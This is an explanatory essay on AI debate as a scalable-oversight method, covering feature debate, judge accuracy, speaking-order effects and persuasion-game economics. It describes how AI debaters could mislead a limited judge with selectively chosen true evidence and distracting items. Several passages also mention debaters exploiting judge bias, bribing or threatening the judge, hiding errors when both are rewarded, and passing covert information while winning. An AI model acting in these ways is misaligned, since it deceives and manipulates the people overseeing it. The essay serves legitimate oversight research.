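# Debate before a judge who can check only part of the evidence

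## The setting: a judge who can check little and two debaters who see everything

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people responsible for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two slightly different meanings of the term. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human oversight during training, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A method that helps a supervisor who has too little time may not help one who has too little skill.

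One common way to train AI assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or rank a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters can't do this, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

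One proposed remedy is debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge then only has to decide between two sides that can solve the problem, without having to solve it. Debate remains a research proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using this kind of method in production. The evidence on debate comes from mathematics and from experiments, many of them on games simple enough to analyse completely.

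### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues set out, play runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

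This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, put the game into mathematical form. Chance picks a state of the world, and both debaters see all of it. The judge knows only how likely the various states were beforehand. The debaters name their answers at the same moment, argue in alternation, and collect their pay once the judge has reached a final belief. In the version that Kovařík and Carey study most closely, answers are numbers between 0 and 1, and the first debater receives

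|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

where b is the judge's final belief and a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. The second debater receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Suppose the first debater answers 0.8, the second answers 0.4, and the judge ends at 0.7. The first is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, so the first gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. The truth appears nowhere in the formula. A debater earns its pay by being close to what the judge ends up believing, and honesty pays only in so far as the rules pull that belief towards the truth.

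Most analysis of the game assumes optimal play. Each debater follows the minimax rule, which means it assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply available and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the first debater has two possible openings. Opening A gives it a 0.9 or 0.3 probability of winning, depending on the reply, and opening B gives it 0.6 or 0.5. Against a competent opponent, A yields 0.3 and B yields 0.5, so the debater plays B. The value of this small game, meaning the result when both sides play as well as possible, is 0.5.

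The hope for this design rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, a liar loses to a competent opponent and the best opening answer is the true one. But this reasoning assumes optimal play, which is a demanding assumption. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training under the weak judge has converged, but most experiments simply instruct existing models to argue.

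Without the opponent, the game becomes consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced the term and use consultancy as a comparison for debate. They assign the expert the correct answer half of the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and they let it write twice as much, so that a round contains as much argument as a round of debate. They intend this as a worst case of training on human feedback, since a model trained that way might well be right more than half of the time. Kenton and colleagues also study open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

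In all these games the judge has an inspection budget, the number of items it may check before deciding. The unit varies, and in the 2018 image experiment it was the pixel. Kovařík and Carey let their judge examine 2N pieces of evidence, N from each debater. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn from a story of about 27,700, so one round revealed no more than 1.8% of the text. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count bits. Their "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the original input and the debaters' messages together, to reach the right verdict however the dishonest debater plays. The messages may be much longer than the part the judge reads.

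Whatever the unit, the judge needs something to check that the debaters cannot falsify. Irving and colleagues remark that two people cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

### One hundred records

Suppose an archive has 100 records, at most one of which contains a fatal flaw. The judge must say whether the archive is sound, but has time to read only five records. The judge starts out thinking that a flaw is as likely as not.

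Suppose first that the judge picks five records at random. If the archive has a flaw, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. Finding nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the archive is sound. Five clean records are certain if the archive is sound and 95% likely if it is flawed, so the judge's belief in a flaw should fall only from 50% to 48.7%.

Now suppose a lone adviser, who earns a fee only if the judge says "sound", picks the five records. A flawed archive still holds 99 clean records, so the adviser can always show five of those. Since the judge will see five clean records whether or not a flaw exists, seeing them is not evidence, and the judge's belief should stay at 50%. A larger budget helps only if it lets the judge check all 100 records, because the adviser has 99 clean ones to show.

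Adding an opponent changes the result. The opponent has also seen the archive, and it earns the fee if the judge says "flawed". If record 63 contains the flaw, the opponent names record 63, and the judge reads it and has four readings left. If the archive is sound, the opponent can name any record and the judge will find nothing wrong there. The first debater can foresee this and gains nothing by calling a flawed archive sound. One reading would be enough even if the archive held a million records. A procedure that theorists call cross-examination extends the same idea to long chains of reasoning. All of this assumes that the opponent can find the flaw and that the judge will recognise it on reading.

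The advantage disappears with a different question. Suppose an archive holds either 60 good records and 40 bad ones or the reverse, and the judge must decide whether most are good. The debater arguing for "mostly good" shows three good records, and its opponent shows two bad ones. All five are genuine, but the judge would see three good and two bad in either archive, or in any other with at least that many of each, because the counts reflect how many records each side was allowed to show.

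Five records read at random point to the right archive about 69% of the time, while the debate leaves the judge no better off than guessing. No single record determines the majority, so neither debater can show the judge conclusive evidence. The debaters, who can only show individual records, might do better if they could also make claims about batches of them. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about counting prime numbers in which the opponent keeps picking out a false subtotal until only one number is left to check.

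### Too little evidence, too little computation, too little time

The limit of five records could represent several handicaps. The judge may not have seen the items that determine the answer, in which case showing them solves the problem. The judge may see everything but be unable to work out what follows from it, as a novice at the board game Go can see the whole position and still not find the best move. Or the judge may be able to read everything and work it all out in a month, but have only an afternoon to do it.

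Theorists first limited the judge's computation. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can read a whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that this ignores the practical cost of oversight, since human time is usually among the most expensive resources, and their measure limits how much the judge reads. Michael and colleagues instead penalize the judge for extra rounds. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each further round requested. If the judge already assigns the correct answer 80%, another round must raise that to about 83% to offset the penalty.

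A judge who sees little needs different help from a judge who is short of computation. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a report posted on LessWrong in 2026 without peer review, considers the extreme case of a judge with unlimited computing power and a narrow view. Arguments are useful to a judge who is short of computation, but this one has no use for them because it can work out from the items in front of it anything the debaters could have argued. A game in which the debaters only reveal items therefore mainly tests how well a judge copes with missing evidence, and good results there are weak grounds for expecting good results when the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

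In toy games the limit on evidence is artificial, because the experimenter has the whole picture and hides most of it from the judge. Irving and colleagues explain that they replaced a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more" because AI systems in 2018 were still weaker than people at most tasks, which made a real gap in ability hard to arrange. That reason has largely lapsed, but the setup is still useful because the experimenter knows the true answer and can count errors. If no available human could answer the question, nobody could tell whether the debate had worked.

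Kenton and colleagues consider hidden text too narrow a test, since the lasting differences between people and much stronger systems are likely to include mathematics, logic and creativity. They therefore added tasks in which a weaker model judges stronger ones and sees everything they see. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) created another kind of gap by giving the debaters a calculator that the judge lacked. Both studies used questions with known answers.

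### Two ways of counting correct answers

Selection accuracy is how often the first debater commits to the true answer, and judge accuracy is how often the judge's final answer is true. Selection accuracy matters most after training because, as Irving and colleagues note, users can then take the system's answer and skip the debate.

Selection accuracy and the judge's accuracy can differ widely. In another version of the archive example, there is still at most one flaw, but both debaters name an answer, and the judge sees the records they show but not the answers they named. The first debater names the true answer, because if it lied it would lose to an opponent who told the truth and showed the flaw. The opponent then does best by naming the same answer. Since the debaters agree, neither cares which records the judge sees, and the judge again reads five more or less random records. Selection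 accuracy is 100%, but a judge who says "flawed" only on seeing a flaw will be right about every sound archive and about 5% of the flawed ones, or 52.5% overall.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports the same effect in an experiment where the judge saw 4 of the 36 cells in an image of a handwritten digit. Under a rule that let the debaters agree, the first debater's answer was right roughly 88 to 94% of the time, and the judge's about 58%. The judge's accuracy was a little below a classifier's accuracy on random cells, which was 60.6%. The gap between debater and judge closed when the judge could also see the debaters' claims.

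A high judge accuracy can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a method they call OpenTrust, in which an AI picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly tell the truth, the judge would score well even though the method provides no oversight. In a trial Sudhir's team ran on school mathematics, one model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The team proposes measuring the advantage a method gives to honesty. This is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

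All of these measures concern the answer to the debated question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's model, a debater can use these choices to pass the judge information about a matter outside the question and still win.

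## How true but selected evidence misleads a judge

*JANUS* (2026) reviews earlier research on how true statements can mislead, including work on paltering, the strategic use of true statements to create a false impression. Selecting which evidence to show can also create a false impression, even when nobody frames or interprets it.

Consider again the archive of 100 records with at most one flaw, and the lone adviser who earns a fee only if the judge says "sound". Suppose the judge can now read 99 records, and the adviser hands over 99 clean ones. If the judge treats them as a random draw, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to about 1%, because a random draw of 99 records from a flawed archive would miss the flaw only once in 100 tries. But the adviser could have found 99 clean records in a flawed archive every time, so the judge has learned nothing and should have stayed at 50%.

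A naive judge updates on the items shown as if nobody had chosen them. Kovařík and Carey study such a judge in a model they call feature debate, which is simple enough for them to prove when the true answer wins and when it loses.

### A world made of features

In feature debate, a world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. A question is a function that turns the list into an answer between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

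The debaters see every feature and name their answers as before, and a coin toss decides who argues first. On each turn, a debater reveals the true value of one feature that is still hidden. After N turns each, the judge has used up its inspection budget of 2N features and reports its posterior mean, which is the average answer across all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely each world was at the start. As before, a debater's payoff is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

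Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because such a lie would not benefit them. The judge can verify any one feature, so if a debater misreports one, the opponent points to it, the judge checks it, and the liar takes a penalty. One check per debate is enough, because a single exposed lie makes lying a losing move. A debater can still be dishonest in which answer it names and which features it leaves hidden.

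The judge knows how likely each world was and calculates correctly from each value it sees. Its only mistake is to ignore who picked the features and why. This can mislead the judge even when both sides get to speak. In the example of the archive that held either 60 good records and 40 bad ones or the reverse, one debater showed three good records and the other showed two bad ones. A naive judge would end up about 60% confident that most records are good, whichever archive it faced, only because one side had an extra turn.

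A sceptical judge would take into account that the debaters selected their evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how a judge should set the rule for picking a winner in advance, given that the debaters will choose their verifiable arguments with that rule in mind.

Kovařík and Carey define a debate's error as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, so their results are about selection accuracy. They call a debate truth-promoting if this error is zero in every possible world when both sides play optimally.

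### Which answers win

After the debaters name two different answers, the one with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's belief and the other tries to lower it. The last speaker has an advantage because it can respond to everything the opponent has shown, and the opponent cannot reply. Suppose that under optimal play the belief ends at 0.3 when the debater with the lower answer speaks last, and at 0.6 when the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are then exactly those from 0.3 to 0.6.

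Suppose a debater answers 0.8 and its opponent answers 0.5. If the debater speaks last, the belief ends at 0.6 and its payoff is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. If it speaks first, the belief ends at 0.3 and its payoff is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Averaged over the coin toss for speaking order, it loses 0.2, which is how far its answer lies above the interval. When both answers lie inside the interval, gains and losses cancel. For example, a debater at 0.5 facing an opponent at 0.4 gains 0.1 when it speaks last and loses 0.1 when it speaks first.

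This calculation does not depend on the true answer. If the truth is 0.9, both debaters will still name something between 0.3 and 0.6, so the error will be at least 0.3 and could be as large as 0.6. The debate is truth-promoting only if the interval shrinks to a single point at the true answer.

The judge's belief ends at the true answer, whichever debater speaks first, whenever each debater has enough turns to prove the truth alone. Suppose the answer depends on at most N features and each debater has N turns. The debater who benefits from the truth can then reveal every relevant feature, whatever the opponent does. The judge reads 2N features in all, but the guarantee covers only questions with at most N relevant features, because the opponent may spend its turns on irrelevant ones.

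When a question depends on N + 1 features, one more than an honest debater can show, the error can reach its maximum of 1. Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood and ask whether the first N + 1 features all equal exactly 1. An unseen feature has zero probability of being exactly 1, so the naive judge's belief stays at 0 until it has seen all N + 1. In the world where they all equal 1, the true answer is yes, but an honest debater can show only N of them and the opponent will not show the last. The winning answer is therefore 0, and the error is 1. That world itself has probability zero, so this worst case is weak evidence about typical ones. On a different question that also depends on N + 1 features, the error is ½ in every world.

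### Three ways for the truth to lose

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which feature debate does badly, each with a counterpart in ordinary argument.

**Unfair questions.** Suppose three features are each true or false with equal probability, and the question is whether all three are true (a logical AND). All three are in fact true, and each debater has one turn. The naive judge starts with a 1/8 belief that the answer is yes. The honest debater answers yes and shows one true feature, which raises the belief to 1/4. The liar answers no and shows an irrelevant feature, so the belief stays at 1/4. The honest debater loses 0.5 and the liar gains the same amount. Debaters who foresee this will both answer 1/4, and the error is 3/4.

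Proving yes takes three reveals, while revealing one false feature is enough to prove no. In the other seven of the eight equally likely worlds, the right answer is no, and the debate leads the judge to it every time. The average error is therefore only about 0.09, slightly better than the 0.125 a judge would get by always saying no. A longer list of features makes a true "yes" harder to defend. With ten features and one turn per debater, the honest debater can raise the judge's belief in yes only to 1 in 512.

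The naive judge also misses a clue in this example. The opponent had every reason to show a false feature but showed something irrelevant, which suggests that it had no false feature to show.

**Unstable questions.** Now suppose the question is whether an odd number of the three features are true. This function is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". After the judge has seen any two features, the third is still equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the judge's belief stays at ½ until the judge has seen all three. Suppose each debater has two turns. Together they could reveal all three features, but the debater who would lose if the judge learned the truth spends its turns on irrelevant features, and its opponent can reveal only two of the three that matter, so both debaters do best by answering ½.

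Here the error is ½ in all eight worlds, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky case. The debate leaves the judge's belief unchanged, so it doesn't help the judge, but it doesn't make the judge confident of anything false either. The problem also depends on the rule that debaters may reveal only single features. Allowing claims about intermediate steps, such as whether an odd number of the first two features are true, would fix the problem in this example.

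A small change makes XOR mislead the judge more. Suppose there are five relevant features, all true, but the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being true. It starts by giving "odd" a probability of about 5%. After seeing one true feature, it still expects the rest to be false, so that probability jumps to 96%. A second true feature lowers it to 3%, and a third raises it to 98%. Each true feature moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. If each debater has two turns, whoever speaks last can decide the outcome by showing another true feature to change the judge's answer or an irrelevant one to leave it unchanged.

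With an accurate judge, this would almost never happen, because five such features would all be true in only one in ten billion worlds. But a judge may be wrong about how rare the features are. Kovařík and Carey warn that behaviour that occurs only in extremely unusual worlds under an unbiased judge could become normal under a biased one.

**Distracting evidence.** Some facts look damning until someone explains them. Suppose an auditor is 80% confident that a company's accounts are honest. One debater then shows a large payment to the director's brother. A board resolution had approved the payment for real work, but the auditor thought both the payment and such a resolution very unlikely. If each had a 1% chance, the auditor's confidence falls below 1% on seeing the payment. The honest debater then has to use a turn to show the resolution, which brings the confidence back to 80%. Both debaters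 have used a turn without advancing the main argument.

This trade favours the dishonest debater, because it had no better use for its turn. If the honest side has five turns and needs three to prove its case, it can explain two alarming items and still finish. If there is a third, it must leave either an item unexplained or its proof incomplete. In a harsher version of the example, Kovařík and Carey make the explanation of each alarming item depend on several features, so the honest side needs several turns to answer one turn by the dishonest side.

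This is consistent with the guarantee that N rounds are enough for N features. Each alarm and each explanation counts as a relevant feature, so adding three alarms and their explanations raises the number of rounds at which the guarantee applies from three to nine. A judge who does not know how many alarms are possible cannot tell how long the debate needs to be.

### When hidden evidence does less harm

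In the AND, XOR and stalling examples, a feature's importance depends on other features that the judge may not have seen. Kovařík and Carey prove better results for two kinds of question where the judge can put some limit on what the hidden features might do.

In one of them, the features are independent pieces of evidence about a single hidden fact. Once we know whether the fact is true, learning one feature doesn't help us predict the others. Kovařík and Carey give the example of questionnaire results from people who did not influence one another.

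Independent pieces of evidence add up if we measure belief in log-odds. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. With base-2 logarithms, each unit doubles the odds, so 0 means 50%, 1 means odds of 2 to 1 (67%), 2 means 4 to 1 (80%) and 3 means 8 to 1 (89%). An independent piece of evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 3 units, whatever else the judge has seen.

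Each debater's best strategy is therefore to show the strongest items on its side. The speaking order makes no difference, and the only optimal answer is the starting log-odds, plus the N strongest items in favour, minus the N strongest items against.

Suppose a claim starts at 50%. One item of evidence raises its log-odds by 3 bits, and six others lower them by 1 bit each. A judge who sees all the evidence ends with log-odds of 3 − 6 = −3, or a probability of about 11%. The debater arguing for the claim has only one useful item and shows irrelevant ones after that.

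| Turns for each debater | Shown in favour | Shown against | Log-odds | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 11% |

A short debate favours the side with a few strong items over the side with many weak ones. After one turn each, five items against the claim are still hidden. Together they are worth 5 units, which is the gap between the judge's 2 and the correct −3. In general, the judge's error in log-odds is the difference in strength between the hidden evidence on the two sides. If the hidden evidence is about equally strong on both sides, the judge will be about right even though it has seen little.

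If the debaters show their strongest items first, the judge can also estimate how wrong it might be. After one turn each, the judge knows that no hidden item against the claim is worth more than 1 unit. If it also knows that seven items matter in total, the five hidden ones can lower the log-odds by at most 5, to −3. But the item in favour was worth 3, so the hidden ones could instead raise the log-odds by as much as 15. The estimate is therefore correct but not very helpful, because the true probability could lie anywhere between 11% and near certainty.

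The judge can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. Suppose one debater answered yes and the other no, the log-odds are 4, three rounds remain, and the losing side's last item was worth 1. That side can recover at most 3 units, so the judge can end the debate without changing who wins.

The other favourable case covers questions in which some features matter less than others by a known amount. Kovařík and Carey now let debaters reveal only one binary digit of a feature per turn, and each feature's digits must be revealed in order. The first digit shows the judge whether the feature lies in the upper or lower half of its range, and each later digit halves the remaining range.

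They also assume that the answer is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the features change. In their version, changing the first feature can move the answer by at most L/2, changing the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on. The constant L also limits how far the answer can vary across all worlds.

An honest debater can then use its turns where the uncertainty is largest. Over ten turns it can reveal four digits of the first feature, three of the second, two of the third and one of the fourth. The unrevealed digits of each of these four features can change the answer by at most L/32, and all the later features together can change it by at most L/16. The total is 6/32 of L, or about 19% of the largest possible range. The opponent's turns can only reduce this, since they also reveal true digits.

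Kovařík and Carey state the general bound as L divided by 2^k, where k is √N rounded down. Their proof supports this for long debates, but for ten rounds the formula gives 12.5%, a tighter bound than the 19% the proof's steps yield.

The error shrinks steadily, well before the judge has seen every feature. But this depends on knowing in advance how much each feature can matter. In an XOR of ten features, changing the tenth alone flips the answer from 0 to 1, so L would have to be at least 1,024 and the bound would be too loose to be useful for a short debate.

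### Speaking order as a warning sign

In the earlier example, the belief ended at 0.3 or 0.6 depending on who spoke last. If two debaters both name answers inside that interval, the one who speaks last gains the distance between their answers, which is at most 0.3. Even if the truth is in the middle, at 0.45, it can be optimal for a debater to name an answer 0.15 away from it. A large last-mover advantage therefore makes a large error possible.

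The people running a debate can test it without knowing the truth by running it in both orders and seeing how much the result changes. Kovařík and Carey propose as a common-sense rule that if reversing the order significantly changes the payoffs, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Tossing a coin for the order makes the game fair to the debaters but does not remove the possible error.

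If the order is fixed and known, the debaters' best answers become partly random. With the same interval, the second speaker would choose 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability and gain 0.15 on average.

The test can detect a problem but can't rule one out. The belief ends at 1/4 in the AND example and at ½ with three fair XOR features, in either order. Neither case shows a last-mover advantage, yet both leave large errors. With the skewed XOR, by contrast, the last speaker can move the belief across nearly the whole scale.

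In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions before a weaker model acting as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker. They attribute this to the second speaker's extra chance to attack and to having the last word. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not show how much this preference reduced the judge's accuracy.

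In the later study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. They then presented the arguments in both orders, which turned 100 pairs of opposing statements into 200 debates. Simultaneous writing removes the advantage of replying last, and using both orders helps cancel any preference the judge has for a position on the page.

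Human judges may instead favour the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey allow that this could happen in some real debates, because people tend to hold on to what they hear first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two language models. The participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

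That gap is large, but the study used only four stories. The true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some or all of the gap could come from two of the stories being easier. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories. If the order effect is real, it would still be a warning sign, even though it is the opposite of the one in feature debate.

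### What the model leaves out

Kovařík and Carey chose feature debate because it is simple, and they list several ways real debates differ from it. Their judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each world is and changes them only in response to the values of the features. A real judge may start with a bias, and debaters may learn to exploit it or even to bribe or threaten the judge. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

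Wording can also matter when the facts stay the same. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to keep to the facts of the story, then rewrote one side's arguments using devices such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Across all the devices, the rewrites moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). There was too little data to show an effect for any one device. The team also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one language-model judge, so the figure may overstate what an ordinary debater would achieve.

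Feature debate also assumes that both debaters know everything and play perfectly. If one is more skilful, it may win from the weaker position, and a losing debater may deliberately complicate the argument, hoping to get lucky. If the game stops being zero-sum, for instance because both debaters are rewarded when both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's errors. Kovařík and Carey suggest that the judge could hold a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they note that this might be harder to decide than the original question. They also leave open which real debates resemble the favourable cases, where the evidence is independent or the importance of each feature is known.

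The omission they think is most promising to fix is that debaters can only reveal single features. In an ordinary argument over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, one side might say that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other might reply that it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits its speaker to further claims about smaller parts of the picture, and a debater who describes the real picture can stay consistent more easily. Eventually one side says that a certain pixel is white and the other says brown, and the judge can decide the debate by looking at that pixel.

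## How a judge should read evidence chosen by interested parties

The naive judge in feature debate goes wrong because it ignores who chose the evidence and why. Economists have long studied how a judge should allow for that choice, using models in which an interested party can hide facts but can't falsify them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called such situations persuasion games and analyzed one between a salesman and a buyer.

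### What silence reveals

The salesman has several pieces of data about his product, and his commission grows with the amount the buyer orders. He can report the data exactly, report them vaguely or withhold them, but he cannot misreport them, because truth-in-advertising laws might forbid it or a product demonstration might expose him. The buyer is in the judge's position and has to estimate the product's quality.

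Suppose the data amount to a single grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. A buyer who hears nothing might assume the average, which is 3. But then a seller with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it, so a silent seller has at most a 3, and the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. Now a seller with a 3 gains by proving it, which lowers the estimate for silent sellers to 1.5, and a seller with a 2 then gains by proving it too. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the buyer should read silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

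In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. The reports he chooses can't leave the buyer with a higher estimate either, because a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, which would be impossible if some were too high and none too low. The buyer's estimate is therefore always the same as it would be after full disclosure. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes anything withheld is as unfavourable as the report allows.

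This works only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. In Milgrom's model, the salesman can prove even that he has reported everything he knows. Suppose instead that quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that only half of all sellers have a test result to show. Sellers with results above about 0.41 will then show them, and the buyer will treat every silent seller as if their quality were about 0.41. Sellers with worse results will stay silent, because the buyer can't tell them apart from sellers who have no result.

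### When the judge has room for only a few items

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data, which gives the salesman an innocent reason to leave some out. He assumes that the data are independent given the product's quality, and that a better result is always a stronger sign of quality. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the k most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that each hidden result is no better than the worst one shown.

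Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the salesman has the results of ten tests. A good product passes each test with probability 80%, and a bad one with probability 40%. The salesman may show the buyer three results, and he chooses three passes. A naive buyer doubles the odds for each pass and becomes 89% confident that the product is good. A sceptical buyer asks how often the salesman could have found three passes among ten tests. He could nearly always find them for a good product, but he could also find them 83% of the time for a bad one, so the sceptical buyer's confidence rises only to 55%.

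If the salesman shows just two passes, the naive buyer is 80% confident that the product is good. The sceptical buyer puts the probability below 0.1%, because the salesman had room to show a third pass and so the other eight tests must have failed. The buyer can therefore still infer a lot from missing results when the salesman leaves part of his allowance unused. Once the salesman has filled it, a sceptical buyer can avoid false confidence but can't work out what the missing results were.

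### When competition can replace scepticism

A second interested party might supply what the first one leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge may not need competition if it reasons strategically and knows which facts matter and what each party wants. If the judge lacks either that reasoning or that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for a lack of strategic reasoning when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

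Suppose two lawyers have the same documents, and each may file as many as they like. If one lawyer gains exactly what the other loses, any document that would change the verdict helps one of them, and that lawyer files it. Even a naive judge then decides correctly, because nothing important is missing. But if a document would embarrass both clients, neither lawyer files it, and a naive judge doesn't notice that it's missing.

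A judge who can make only a few checks loses this protection, so the naive judge in feature debate can go wrong even though the debaters' interests are exactly opposed. A judge with few checks therefore needs a good rule for interpreting the evidence, whether it comes from one party or two.

### One check on two values

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) looked for the best rule when the judge can make only one check. In one of their examples, a worker who has held two similar jobs applies for a third. The worker knows how well each earlier job went and wants the new one regardless. The employer wants to hire only if the worker's average performance was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer.

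Let the performance in each job be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and the two jobs independent. Hiring is right if the two numbers add up to at least 1, which happens half the time. Suppose the employer ignores the worker, picks a job at random and hires if the performance there was at least 1/2. The employer is then wrong 1/4 of the time, with bad hires and wrongful rejections equally common. For example, a worker with 0.7 and 0.1 should be rejected but gets hired if the employer picks the first job.

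If the worker picks the job and the threshold stays the same, the error is still 1/4. A worker who deserves the new job always has at least one value of 1/2 or more, so the employer no longer rejects any deserving workers. But half of the undeserving workers also have such a value, and the employer hires all of them.

The employer can do better by keeping the worker's choice and raising the threshold. With a threshold t of at least 1/2, the probability of error is

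(1 − t)² + (2t − 1)²/2

The first term covers workers the employer wrongly hires, who have one value of at least t but a total below 1. The second covers workers the employer wrongly rejects, whose values are both below t but add up to at least 1.

| Threshold | Wrongly hired | Wrongly rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 2% | 18% |
| 2/3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
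| 0.75 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 32% | 33% |

The lowest error is 1/6, at a threshold of 2/3. If a bad hire harms the employer twice as much as a wrongful rejection, the best threshold rises to 3/4.

An employer who reads the evidence sceptically arrives at the same threshold of 2/3. A worker who can choose which job the employer checks will name the one they do better. If their performance there is 0.6, their performance in the other job must lie between 0 and 0.6, and the chance that it reaches the 0.4 needed for a total of 1 is one in three. If the better value is 2/3, the probability that the worker deserves to be hired is one half, and above 2/3 it is higher. A naive employer would assume that the other value could be anything from 0 to 1, and would therefore hire at 1/2 or more. The naive employer errs 1/4 of the time and the sceptical employer 1/6 of the time, although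 both check only one job.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the probability of error below 1/6, even if the worker can make any claim and the employer can choose at random which job to check. Consider three workers, with values (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). Only the first deserves the job, but the other two can copy whatever that worker tells the employer. If the employer responds by rejecting, the first worker is wrongly rejected. If the employer checks the first job and accepts a 0.6, the second worker can make the same claim and be wrongly accepted. If the employer checks the second job instead, the third worker can do the same. Randomising spreads the error among the three but can't remove it, so their probabilities of error add up to at least 1.

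The proof divides part of the square of possible values into such threes. Deserving workers with both values at most 2/3 make up 1/18 of all workers. Each of them forms a three with the two undeserving workers obtained by subtracting 1/3 from one value or the other, so these threes contribute an error of at least 1/18. Two other families of threes also contribute at least 1/18 each, so the total error is at least 1/6.

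Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a rule under which the worker reports both values, and the employer checks one at random and hires if the report was accurate. An undeserving worker can report one value truthfully, inflate the other, and be hired half the time. The error is again 1/4.

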